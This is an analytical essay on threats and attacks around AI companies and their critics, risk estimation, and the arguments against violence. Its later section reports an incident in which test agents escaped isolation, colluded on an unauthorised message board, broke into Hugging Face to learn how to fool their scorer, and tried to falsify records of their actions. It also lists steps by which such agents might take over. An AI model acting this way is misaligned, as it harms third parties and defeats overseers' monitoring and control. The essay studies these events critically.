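The guide advises critics to vary their routines, leave copies of sensitive documents with friends and consider hiring bodyguards, partly on the grounds that "absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence". But a careful investigation that finds no sign of murder is evidence against murder, because it would probably have found something if there had been one. Precautions can still make sense when a threat is unlikely, which is why people lock their doors in safe neighbourhoods. The guide also says companies have a "standard playbook" of threatening people while denying it. Some threats do work like that, but someone who treats every denial as confirmation has no way to learn that she is safe.

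### Whether mistreating critics is a sign of dangerous technology

OpenAI's subpoenas are probably weak evidence that its technology is dangerous, because it was fighting a lawsuit and trying to complete a very valuable restructuring, and would have had those reasons to send them even if the technology were harmless. Someone who already fears superintelligence may still feel that a subpoena at dinner time confirms her fear.

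Suppose she puts the chance that OpenAI's technology will cause a catastrophe at 10%. She thinks the company would have a 30% chance of subpoenaing its critics if it will, and a 25% chance if it won't. After hearing about the subpoenas, she should raise her estimate to:

(0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.25) ≈ 0.12

Companies with ordinary products have treated their critics worse, so such treatment does not show that a product endangers humanity. In 2019 eBay employees sent live cockroaches and a bloody pig mask to a couple who published a newsletter critical of the company. In 1966 General Motors admitted hiring private detectives to investigate Ralph Nader, who had written that its Corvair was dangerously unstable. Federal tests published in 1972 found that the car was no more likely to roll over than some of its competitors. Nader disputed the tests, but the company's investigation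 of him did not show whether the car was safe.

A company's attempt to silence someone is more informative when that person has seen something outsiders haven't. If OpenAI had tried to stop a researcher from publishing a failed safety test, that would be a much better reason for alarm than a subpoena to Calvin, whose knowledge was about legislation. Gag clauses also make silence less reassuring. Before May 2024, outsiders might have taken comfort from how few former OpenAI employees criticised the company, without knowing that many had promised not to.

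A company's honesty also affects the risk itself. Governments and the public still learn much of what they know about frontier models from the companies that build them. A company that hides bad news about its contracts may also hide bad news about its models, which would give others less chance to correct a dangerous mistake. This is a good argument for outside audits, but it doesn't help estimate how hard a superintelligence would be to control.

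### Whether critics back down

Calvin and Johnston both kept campaigning. Calvin waited about two months to post about his subpoena, to avoid distracting people from SB 53, and the post went viral. The clearest damage was financial. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* reports that Johnston tried to buy legal insurance afterwards and every insurer turned him down, at least one explicitly because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. Being unable to get insurance could weaken a small group however brave its founder is, and Johnston called it "another way of constraining speech".

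These two cases probably make critics look more resilient than they are, because someone who quietly gave up after a legal threat would be unlikely to tell a reporter. Research on government surveillance suggests that such people exist. Jon Penney, a legal scholar, found in 2016 that views of terrorism-related Wikipedia articles fell by about 20% after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance in 2013, although reading them was legal. Committed activists may instead become more willing to break rules, as the survey of Extinction Rebellion's mailing list suggested. Nobody seems to have studied whether critics of AI companies react in the same ways. If they do, being watched or subpoenaed will discourage casual supporters and make the people who remain more willing to break rules.

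Targeting a critic can also give him publicity and money. General Motors' president had to apologise to Nader at a Senate hearing in March 1966, and Congress passed a car safety law that September. Nader sued the company for invading his privacy, settled for $425,000 and spent the money on more consumer campaigning.

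## Threats and attacks against AI companies and their supporters

Between November 2025 and December 2026, a small number of people allegedly threatened or attacked AI executives, their staff or, in one case, a politician who had backed a data centre. The publicly reported attacks injured nobody at an AI company. Only the firebombing of Sam Altman's home has a well-documented link to fear of AI itself, and the accused man's lawyer says his client was psychotic at the time.

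### The lockdown at OpenAI

On 21 November 2025 OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors because a man connected with Stop AI might want to hurt them. The man was Sam Kirchner, the group's co-founder, who was awaiting trial with Guido Reichstadter and Wynd Kaufmyn for blocking the company's doors.

According to Stop AI, Kirchner had assaulted another member that week for refusing to give him access to the group's money, and had renounced non-violence. The group said it feared he might get a weapon and use it against AI developers, so it expelled him and warned the police. On the morning of the lockdown, members found his West Oakland home unlocked and empty. No public evidence shows that he went to OpenAI's offices that day or had a weapon, and prosecutors do not appear to have charged him over the alleged threat.

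Kirchner believed that AI could cause human extinction throughout the months when he was blocking doors peacefully, and the people who reported him to the police believed it too. The belief therefore can't fully explain why he changed. The quarrel over money, the coming trial or his state of mind might have mattered more.

### Shots at a councillor's home

On 6 April 2026 someone fired a gun at the home of Ron Gibson, a member of Indianapolis's City-County Council, while he and his young son were inside. Neither was hurt. Gibson had supported a data centre in his district, and he said the attacker had left a note reading "No data centers". Police did not name a suspect in the following days.

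If the note was sincere, the attacker objected to data centres, but the reason could have been electricity bills, noise or the effect on the neighbourhood. The note's three words do not mention superintelligence. The note could also have been meant to mislead, although there is no particular reason to think so.

The shooting fits poorly with the theory that people turn to violence when they have no lawful way to get what they want. Ordinary Americans have obstructed data centres more successfully than any other part of the AI industry, through council votes and planning meetings. But someone who had just lost one of those local disputes might still have felt powerless.

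### The firebombing of Sam Altman's home

Federal prosecutors say that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman. They allege that he threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home at about 3:30 a.m. on 10 April, Courthouse News reported. The bomb set an exterior gate alight, according to Newsday (2026).

The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) alleges that Moreno-Gama then went to OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police allegedly found him there with incendiary devices and a document that opposed AI, called for killing AI executives and investors, and listed names and addresses. Prosecutors say he also admitted in the document that he had tried to kill Altman, and that he emailed a version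 to his former college in Texas the same day.

He faces both federal and state charges. The federal charges are attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and possessing an unregistered firearm, which carries up to ten. Federal law counts a petrol bomb as a firearm. State prosecutors charged him with attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard, according to ABC News' *Man charged with attempted murder after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail* (2026). A judge held him without bail, Fox News reported.

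Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. His public defender, Diamond Ward, had already called the case "a property crime, at best" and accused prosecutors of overcharging him to curry favour with Altman, the Associated Press (2026) reported. She pointed out that the attack had injured nobody, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). But an attempted murder charge depends on whether he meant to kill, not whether he hurt anybody. The document is important to the prosecution because it allegedly states what he intended.

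In June police were investigating whether Moreno-Gama had help. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that they wanted to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. After his arrest, a housekeeper found a gun in a room registered to him. The phone call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, since the woman could have been a friend who knew nothing of any plan.

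Maxwell also reported that his lawyers were seeking mental-health diversion, which lets a court suspend a case while the defendant gets treatment and possibly dismiss it later. By 8 July they had stopped pursuing this, at least for the time being, although the court heard that he had a qualifying diagnosis. Ward said he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now receiving treatment, and a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). As of July, no court had tried either case.

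The prosecution and the defence may both be partly right about his motive. People with psychosis often build their delusions from whatever their society is worried about, so he could be seriously ill and also acting on a fear that healthy people share. If so, the case shows little about how that fear affects healthy people.

U.S. Attorney Craig Missakian said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama meant to change public policy or coerce officials. An attack meant only to punish Altman would not meet that condition, even if the attacker was afraid of AI.

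### Gunfire two days later, and threats to staff

Early on 12 April, soon after the first attack on Altman, someone fired a gun from a car near his home. Police arrested two people on suspicion of negligently discharging a firearm, an offence that doesn't require intent to hit anyone. The arrests did not establish that this was a second attack on Altman, and police announced no motive connected with AI.

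On 15 April, a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby and said that an executive was "going to be killed". He told the guard that he needed to warn someone, and the encounter ended without violence or an arrest, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article by Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026), *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*. This case is also hard to classify, because he could have been making a threat or sincerely, and perhaps wrongly, reporting one.

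In another case that month, a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly posted a gruesome threat against employees' children. He called it "punishment" for a theft, which suggests he was motivated more by a personal grievance against the company than by fear of what it was building.

Anthropic filed at least nine police reports in 2026 about threats to its staff and offices, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026). Five were about threats that people had typed to Claude, the company's chatbot. Anthropic gave police information identifying those users even when its security staff doubted the threats were credible. Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a man in South Korea threatened Anthropic's headquarters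 in a chat with Claude. The company passed his messages and details to the FBI, and police found no dangerous materials in the operation that followed.

People who type threats to a chatbot may not be trying to intimidate anyone, since they might reasonably assume that no human will read them. Some of these users may have been venting, joking or testing how Claude would reply. But people who expect no human reader may also be candid about what they are planning, so the company could hardly ignore all the threats.

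The incidents have little in common apart from their targets:

| Incident | Apparent motive | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI lockdown, November 2025 | Possibly fear of extinction, alongside a quarrel within Stop AI | No known charge over the alleged threat |
| Shooting at Gibson's home, April 2026 | Opposition to a data centre, if the note is sincere | Police named no suspect in the following days |
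| Firebombing of Altman's home, April 2026 | Fear of extinction and hostility to AI companies, judging by writings attributed to the accused; the defence says psychosis | Not guilty plea in the state case; state and federal cases both pending in July |
| Gunfire near Altman's home, April 2026 | Unknown | Two arrests for negligent discharge |
| Man in Anthropic's lobby, April 2026 | Unknown; possibly a warning | No arrest |
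| Online threat to Anthropic employees' children, April 2026 | Personal grievance | Unclear |
| Threat to Anthropic from South Korea, reported December 2026 | Unknown | Police visit |

### Why these cases can't show that fear causes violence

This list includes only people who allegedly threatened or attacked someone, so it can't show whether fear of AI makes violence more likely. To find out, researchers would need to compare how often people who fear AI attack others with how often everyone else does.

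In The Argument's poll in early summer 2026, 27% of American voters said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. That is more than 40 million people. Even if people from this group had carried out all the incidents above, only about one in five million of them would have been involved.

The rarity of attacks doesn't rule out fear as a cause either. Most smokers never get lung cancer, but doctors know smoking causes it because smokers get it much more often than non-smokers. An equivalent comparison between people who fear AI and people who don't would have to include violence of every kind. Americans commit more than 10,000 murders a year. If murderers expect extinction from AI about as often as voters do, people who expect it commit more than 2,700 of those murders, nearly all for reasons such as robbery, jealousy or a gang dispute, and a single firebombing would not noticeably change the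 total.

Looking only at attacks on AI companies would give a misleading answer about whether fear makes more people violent. People who attack a company usually have something against it, and this would be true even if fear affected only whom violent people attacked. If a young man in a psychotic crisis had never heard of superintelligence, he might have harmed no one, or he might have targeted a senator or a neighbour.

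Warnings about AI probably influence whom a violent person targets, since someone who had never heard that AI was dangerous would have little reason to target Altman, the head of OpenAI. It is much less clear that these warnings increase the number of violent people.

Counting threats over time might help, since threats are far more common than attacks. Researchers could check whether threats to AI companies rose after Jacob Coxon's resignation post in September 2026. They would need to allow for changes in reporting, because after a rival's chief executive is firebombed, a company will probably report messages to the police that it would have ignored a year earlier. This may partly explain Anthropic's nine reports.

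### Who is to blame for the attacks

After the firebombing, some defenders of the AI industry blamed people who warn of extinction. They argued that if campaigners tell millions of people that a few executives are about to kill their children, the campaigners should expect somebody to try to stop those executives by force. In their view, most listeners will do nothing, but a large enough audience will include some unstable people.

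Altman published a photograph of his family, hoping it might discourage the next attacker, and wrote that he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives". He seems to have been referring to a critical magazine article that was mostly about whether people could trust him. In the same post, he called fear of AI justified and asked people to tone down the debate.

Campaign groups quickly condemned the attack. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, said that "violence and intimidation of any kind have no place" in the debate, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Suspect in Molotov attack at Sam Altman's California home*. PauseAI said that Moreno-Gama had no role in the group but joined its forum on the chat platform Discord about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence. Stop AI said he had also joined its forum, asked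 whether talking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when he heard that it would.

Any campaign group would say such things, whether or not it bore some responsibility, so the groups' actions before the firebombing are better evidence. Stop AI reported its own co-founder to the police, despite some damage to its reputation, and PauseAI had broken with Stop AI's founders over law-breaking as mild as blocking a door. A group that was quietly pleased by violence would probably not have done either.

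Altman, Dario Amodei and other heads of AI companies have also warned that AI might kill everyone. If such warnings make the speaker partly responsible for what a frightened stranger does, then these executives share the responsibility, though people who make the accusation don't usually mean to include them.

How people warn of a danger matters, as well as whether they do. Suppose a scientist finds lead in a town's water and publishes her results, and an angry resident then burns down the water company's office. Few people would say she should have kept quiet, provided she was careful about the facts, but they might well blame her if she had called the manager a child-killer who deserved whatever he got. Outside Kaufmyn's trial, David Krueger said that the AI companies had "put a gun to all of our heads". He was making a serious argument about consent, but most people would think force was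 justified against someone holding a gun to their head, and he could have made the argument nearly as well with a different metaphor.

American law is much more permissive than this. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court held that the state can punish someone for advocating violence only if they mean to produce imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. Krueger's remark falls far short of that standard, though a campaigner can be reckless while staying well within the law.

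Other people think the industry's own message has done more harm. Some extremism researchers have pointed to AI executives' habit of describing superintelligence as inevitable, and to how little people trust the government to control it. In September 2026, 39% of Americans trusted neither party to handle AI. A person who hears that the technology may kill her, that nothing can stop it and that politicians won't try could easily conclude that ordinary politics is useless. Nicole Tausch and her colleagues found that people with little hope of bringing about change were more sympathetic to extreme tactics.

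This explanation is at least as plausible as the one about extinction rhetoric, but it has the same weakness. Tens of millions of Americans distrust the government on AI, and hardly any of them have attacked anyone. It is also not known whether Moreno-Gama, if he did what prosecutors allege, had given up on politics first.

The two explanations lead to different advice. If warnings are the main problem, campaigners should tone them down, which would be harmful if the warnings are true. If hopelessness is the main problem, companies should stop calling their product unstoppable, and campaigners should accompany their warnings with lawful ways to act on them. There is a good case for starting with this second set of changes, because they would be worth making even if they prevented no violence.

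### Whether believers in extinction should support violence

Critics sometimes say that anyone who really believed AI was about to kill everyone would support attacks on the people building it. Some conclude that the belief is dangerous, while others conclude that people who hold it but don't support attacks can't be sincere.

Someone can expect the world to end in 2030 without concluding that attacks are justified. That conclusion also requires believing that attacks would make extinction less likely and that it is acceptable to kill a few people to save many.

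Opponents of abortion have faced the same argument for decades. Many of them believe that abortion kills a child, and Americans have about a million abortions a year, so in their view the killing is on the scale of a major war. Yet anti-abortion extremists have murdered 11 people since 1977, according to the National Abortion Federation, and leading anti-abortion groups have condemned such killings. This is no reason to think that the millions who march, donate and vote against abortion don't mean what they say. Most of them think murder is wrong and that the way to end abortion is to change the law.

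### Whether an attack could prevent extinction

If Altman had died in April 2026, OpenAI would have appointed another chief executive, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several Chinese companies would have carried on. The knowledge needed to build frontier models is spread across thousands of people in several countries.

Violence meant to frighten researchers into leaving AI companies might drive some out, but probably those who were already uneasy about the work, whom a worried public should most want inside the companies. The rest would work under heavier guard, and fear for their safety would give companies a good excuse to tell outsiders less about what they are doing.

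An attack could also damage lawful campaigns. Omar Wasow found that peaceful black-led protests in the United States in the 1960s moved nearby white voters towards the Democrats, while violent ones moved them towards the Republicans, possibly by enough to decide the 1968 presidential election. In an experiment published in 2018, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg found that people thought anti-racist protesters less reasonable, and supported them less, after reading that they had been violent. Both studies concerned crowds, and the public may not hold a whole movement responsible for one man's attack. Still, after the firebombing, PauseAI had to explain 34 old messages on a chat forum, which took time it could have spent talking about legislation.

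Believing that billions of lives are at stake doesn't get around this problem, because high stakes multiply the harm of a mistake as well as the benefit of a success. Suppose that an attack has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a delay that lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Suppose it also makes a treaty against superintelligence less likely by a tenth of a percentage point, and that a treaty would lower the risk by 20 points. The expected reduction in risk from the delay is:

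0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001

The expected increase from losing the treaty is 20 times as large:

0.001 × 0.20 = 0.0002

With eight billion people alive, the attack would on average save 80,000 lives and cause 1.6 million deaths. These figures are invented, and nobody has real ones, but they illustrate how a person who cares only about preventing extinction could have an overwhelming reason to oppose violence, and how that reason gets stronger the more she thinks is at stake.

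### What an attack does to its victims

The justification for shooting a gunman who is about to fire into a crowd doesn't extend to attacking an AI executive in bed at 3:30 in the morning, because the executive isn't about to kill anyone. Any danger he contributes to lies in the future and depends on the choices of thousands of other people, and legislators can still prevent it. The philosopher Jeff McMahan thinks that people can lose their protection from harm by being responsible for an unjust threat, but even he requires that harming them be necessary to avert it. His argument also wouldn't justify harming a security guard, who isn't responsible for superintelligence on any sensible view.

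The protesters' best moral argument also can't justify firebombing a house. Reichstadter argues that nobody may expose other people to a grave risk of death without their consent, and a person who sets fire to a building on a residential street does that to everyone nearby.

A strict utilitarian who was certain that extinction was coming and that a murder would prevent it would reject this reply, because she would say that one death matters less than eight billion. But nobody can know either of these things, and a person who feels certain of both has good reason to distrust her own judgement.

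### The chance of being wrong

Specialists' estimates of the danger from AI range from negligible to 99.99%, so many intelligent people must be badly overestimating or underestimating it. Someone who kills to stop superintelligence can't undo the killing if she later changes her mind, whereas someone who only marched against it would have lost some time.

The problem gets worse when many people could each act alone. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the *unilateralist's curse*. If each member of a group decides independently whether to do something drastic, the decision effectively falls to whoever most overestimates its benefits. Suppose that 10,000 people think seriously about whether violence would reduce the risk from AI, that it wouldn't, and that each has only a 0.1% chance of wrongly concluding that it would. The chance that at least one of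 them gets it wrong is:

1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.99995

Nearly all of these people are right, but an attack could still happen. A sensible person who becomes convinced that an attack is justified should therefore ask why almost everyone who shares her fears has concluded the opposite.

Other people could use her reasoning too. Some believe that AI will cure cancer and ageing, and that campaigners who delay it will be responsible for millions of deaths. If believing that someone will cause mass death were enough to justify killing them, these people would have the same justification for attacking Pause AI's organisers as she has for attacking OpenAI's staff.

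### Eliezer Yudkowsky and the airstrikes

People who say that fear of extinction leads to violence often cite Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In a March 2023 article for *Time*, he called for a worldwide, indefinite ban on large AI training runs. He wanted governments to track the chips used for training, enforce the ban through international agreements, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

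He was proposing that states use force under a publicly agreed rule. Almost every law, including the law against theft, ultimately depends on force. A government or company that knew about the treaty could avoid an airstrike by not building the data centre, but an AI executive attacked by a stranger has no rule they could follow to avoid the attack and no court to appeal to. A government's failure to act doesn't justify individuals using force, just as the tax office's failure to pursue someone doesn't entitle a neighbour to lock them up.

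Yudkowsky's proposal is still drastic. An airstrike on a data centre could kill the people working there and start a war, and he accepted that allied countries might have to run some risk of a nuclear exchange. Critics can reasonably think this far too dangerous without claiming that it encourages people to throw petrol bombs. Governments can also be wrong about what another country is hiding, as the United States and Britain were about Iraq's weapons in 2003, so such a treaty would need inspections that all sides trusted before anyone could safely enforce it.

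## How far the feeling of threat tracks the evidence about risk

People had good reason to become more worried about AI in 2026. In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers, and OpenAI took about a week to find out. But this evidence supports some parts of a feeling of threat much better than others. A mother who says that OpenAI is going to get her children killed is making at least five judgements:

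- how likely AI is to kill them
- how soon it might do so
- who would be responsible
- whether anyone intends it
- what would make it less likely

A person who feels threatened can be right about some aspects of a risk and wrong about others. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove because they were afraid to fly. Their fear had a real basis, but driving made them less safe. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more people died on the roads over the following year as a result.

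### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs an online library where people share AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, using a set of 898 problems called ExploitGym. It ran the models as *agents*, AI systems that carry out long tasks using computer tools, and meant to keep them apart from each other and off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got round both restrictions, broke into Hugging Face's systems and obtained login credentials and a limited amount of private data.

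OpenAI gave about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work to METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risk and took no payment. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within hours they had found a way to produce the answer to any problem without solving it, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the automated scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. Their most common reason for the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how agents had found their answers, so the attack gained them nothing.

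The incident showed that capable models can pursue a test score with little regard for rules or other people's property. Some agents noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. They rarely gave up on problems that seemed impossible, and 93% of the problems they discussed on the message board were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. They also tried to falsify records of their own actions. But some agents refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". The investigators found that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, and they reported no plan to harm them.

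It is less clear what the incident shows about the AI people use every day. An internal research model did most of the hacking, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. OpenAI had also left out the safeguards it applies to customers' models. When it added some of them in later tests, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than 100-fold. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, suspected that some of the models had received no alignment training. If so, the incident can't show that such training fails, although he doubted that it would necessarily have prevented the attack (reprinted in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*).

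The evidence about OpenAI's competence is more damning. One of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant this was. OpenAI had software that monitored agents' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a worried customer, whether OpenAI's data was safe, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly a day later.

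Most of this comes from OpenAI, because its agreement with METR and Redwood excluded its safeguards and its handling of the incident from their investigation. OpenAI had no obvious reason to invent its own failures, but it could have left some out. Forlini noticed that OpenAI's report omits the instructions it gave the agents. Those instructions would help outsiders judge how far the agents had strayed.

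### How much one incident should change a risk estimate

Suppose a woman had put the chance that AI is on course to kill everyone at 5%. She thinks an incident like this one had a 90% chance of happening if the danger is real. She gives it a 50% chance if the danger isn't real, because careless testing could cause a break-in even in a world that eventually gets AI under control. With these invented figures, her new estimate should be:

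(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.5) ≈ 0.087

The incident should therefore raise her estimate from 5% to about 8.7%. To reach 50%, she would need evidence 19 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. The break-in would be evidence that strong only if she had thought it almost impossible in a safe world.

Her fear may grow much more than her estimate. She might have thought about AI once a month before July, and now she might lie awake over it. This could be an overreaction, or she may not have been afraid enough before. Most people would lose sleep over an operation with a 5% chance of killing them, let alone their whole family.

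Something like this seems to have happened to a member of the Effective Altruism Forum who works for an AI safety organisation. In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, the author recalls putting the chance of catastrophe at 5% to 15%, "purely in a kind of emotional vibes way", without believing that anything so extreme would really happen. After the incident, the author was "scared, and freaked out". The author credits "the vividness of this incident" with removing a belief that had been "a kind of protective emotional buffer". The post gives no new figure, so we can't tell whether the author's estimate rose too far, but the author had clearly felt too little fear for the old estimate.

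The evidence supports some of the author's changes of mind better than others:

| What the author now thinks | How well the incident supports it |
|---|---|
| Models will break rules and cheat when safeguards are removed | Well, though perhaps only for models without much alignment training |
| OpenAI is reckless | Well |
| The other companies are reckless too | Weakly, since the author only assumes it |
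| AI could escape human control within two years | Weakly, since one break-in says little about dates |
| Serious loss of control is what will happen unless society responds | Weakly, since this also depends on whether companies can fix the problem |

The author had once scoffed at the idea that an AI would "exfiltrate itself" during a laboratory test, which would mean copying out its weights (the numbers that make up a model) so that it could run elsewhere. The agents escaped their restrictions, but there is no public evidence that they took any weights. In Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027…* (2026), 14 forecasters gave a 7% chance that anyone would confirm such a theft by the end of 2026. Their estimate of the chance that a theft took place could be higher, because one could happen without anyone confirming it.

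The post also accuses OpenAI of disclosing things only when others force it to. OpenAI took responsibility within about a day of finding the evidence, which counts against the accusation. But Hugging Face had already announced the break-in by then, so nobody can know whether OpenAI would have come forward otherwise.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent investigators, had more specific reasons for changing her mind. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she lists five things she had got wrong beforehand, including the number of agents, their motive and their willingness to fail their own tests to help the group. These are new facts, and they would be just as informative in a dull spreadsheet. But she also wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt to her more than halfway to AI taking over completely. That is harder to interpret, because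 being halfway to something doesn't tell us the chance of getting there. In her account, the agents would still have to:

1. set up a lasting hidden operation inside the company
2. draw newer and more capable models into it
3. disable the systems meant to detect it
4. gain control of the company
5. seize power from governments that had come to depend on AI

If each step had a 50% chance of following from the one before, the chance of completing all five would be about 3%. If each had a 90% chance, it would be 59%. Cotra also forecast that frontier agents would probably be *capable* of the first step by about the end of February 2027.

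The economist Tyler Cowen was somewhat reassured by how little harm the attack did. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied that this was like feeling better about a hurricane because its first cloud brought only light rain. He is right that a mild first case is weak evidence of how bad later ones could be. But it is some evidence that there will be warnings, so people who feared that the first AI to escape control would also be the last now have a reason to think that less likely.

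### How likely and how soon

The Hugging Face incident can give people a reason to revise their estimate of the risk, but it can't supply the initial estimate. Most people rely on experts for that, and the experts disagree widely. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers for the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. As Kestin and Soares recount, the 1,321 who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures.

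Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the survey and its links to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Only about 15% of the researchers invited took part, and those who were worried may have been more likely to respond. These are reasons to treat the median of 5% with caution, but they don't show that the true figure was lower.

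A newer survey asked about a less extreme catastrophe, in which more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years and AI is the direct cause. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, shortly before the incident, Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gathered these median estimates from a panel of AI experts:

| If AI progress up to 2030 is… | Chance by 2030 | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2100 |
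|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, leaving AI as a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid, with AI matching or beating the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

We can turn these figures into a rough personal risk. If progress is rapid, a person who accepts the 1% figure for 2030 should put her own chance of dying in such a catastrophe between 0.1% (if it kills a tenth of humanity) and 1% (if it kills everyone). A 30-year-old American's chance of dying from any cause over the same period is a little over 0.5%. On this view, AI is already one of the larger dangers she faces, though she will almost certainly survive it through 2030.

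In the same survey, members of the public thought an AI disaster less likely than experts did, which doesn't fit the idea that the public panics about AI while experts stay calm. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median expert put it at 62%, superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate predictions) at 70%, and members of the public at 35%.

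Individual warnings, such as Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade, are often much more alarming. The AI safety researcher Nikola Jurkovic gave a figure of 50% by 2030 in his article "A Warning About AI to My Loved Ones", according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026). Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported that Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Any of them could be right, and some may know things outsiders don't. But researchers who think the risk is 1% seldom make headlines, so people who learn about expert opinion from the news will probably overestimate how much risk the typical expert sees.

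Experts and superforecasters disagree about the risk of extinction from AI, and their forecasting records don't show which group is right. In a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4%. Three years later, Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had done about equally well overall on 38 questions whose answers were by then known.

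Asking AI doesn't help much either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the 2023 survey question. Their median answer was 10%, and nine in ten of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, whereas the human researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 100%. But the models learned from much the same human writing, including published estimates of this risk, so their answers are closer to one opinion than to 241 independent ones.

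Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found that both groups expected AI to have a bigger impact by 2040 than they had nine months earlier. In November, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop frontier development. That is a judgement about policy, and it doesn't show how likely they think a catastrophe is. A researcher who thinks the risk is only 2% could easily want to slow down, since 2% of eight billion people is 160 million.

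### Who would be responsible, and whether they intend it

OpenAI was responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, even though nobody there wanted it to happen, just as a zoo that leaves a cage open is responsible for what the tiger does. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, complained in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that saying an AI "went rogue" lets the company blame the model. This is a fair criticism of the phrase, but a company can be at fault and also have lost control of its model.

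Intent matters partly because it affects what would make people safer. Fines, inspections and embarrassment can all change what a careless company does, because it would much prefer that nobody died, whereas a company that wanted to kill people would look for another way after each failure. The mother who thinks OpenAI is *trying* to kill her children is therefore wrong in a way that makes her situation seem more hopeless than it is. The agents weren't trying to kill anyone either, but this is less comforting because they harmed Hugging Face without any hostility towards it.

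Some harms from AI would have a more obvious culprit than a frontier AI company. When the Forecasting Research Institute's panel considered how AI might kill 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, forecasters most often mentioned errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Those to blame could include an electricity company that trusted a faulty system, a criminal gang or an army. Frontier AI companies are much more central to fears of extinction, because those fears mostly involve someone building an AI that nobody can control.

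### Which responses the evidence supports

OpenAI's investigation supports some ordinary measures, such as isolating tests properly and monitoring agents. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate probably overstates how well monitoring would catch future incidents, because OpenAI made it after learning what to look for. Still, a law requiring companies to monitor their internal tests would address a failure that has actually happened, whereas an attack on OpenAI's staff would not.

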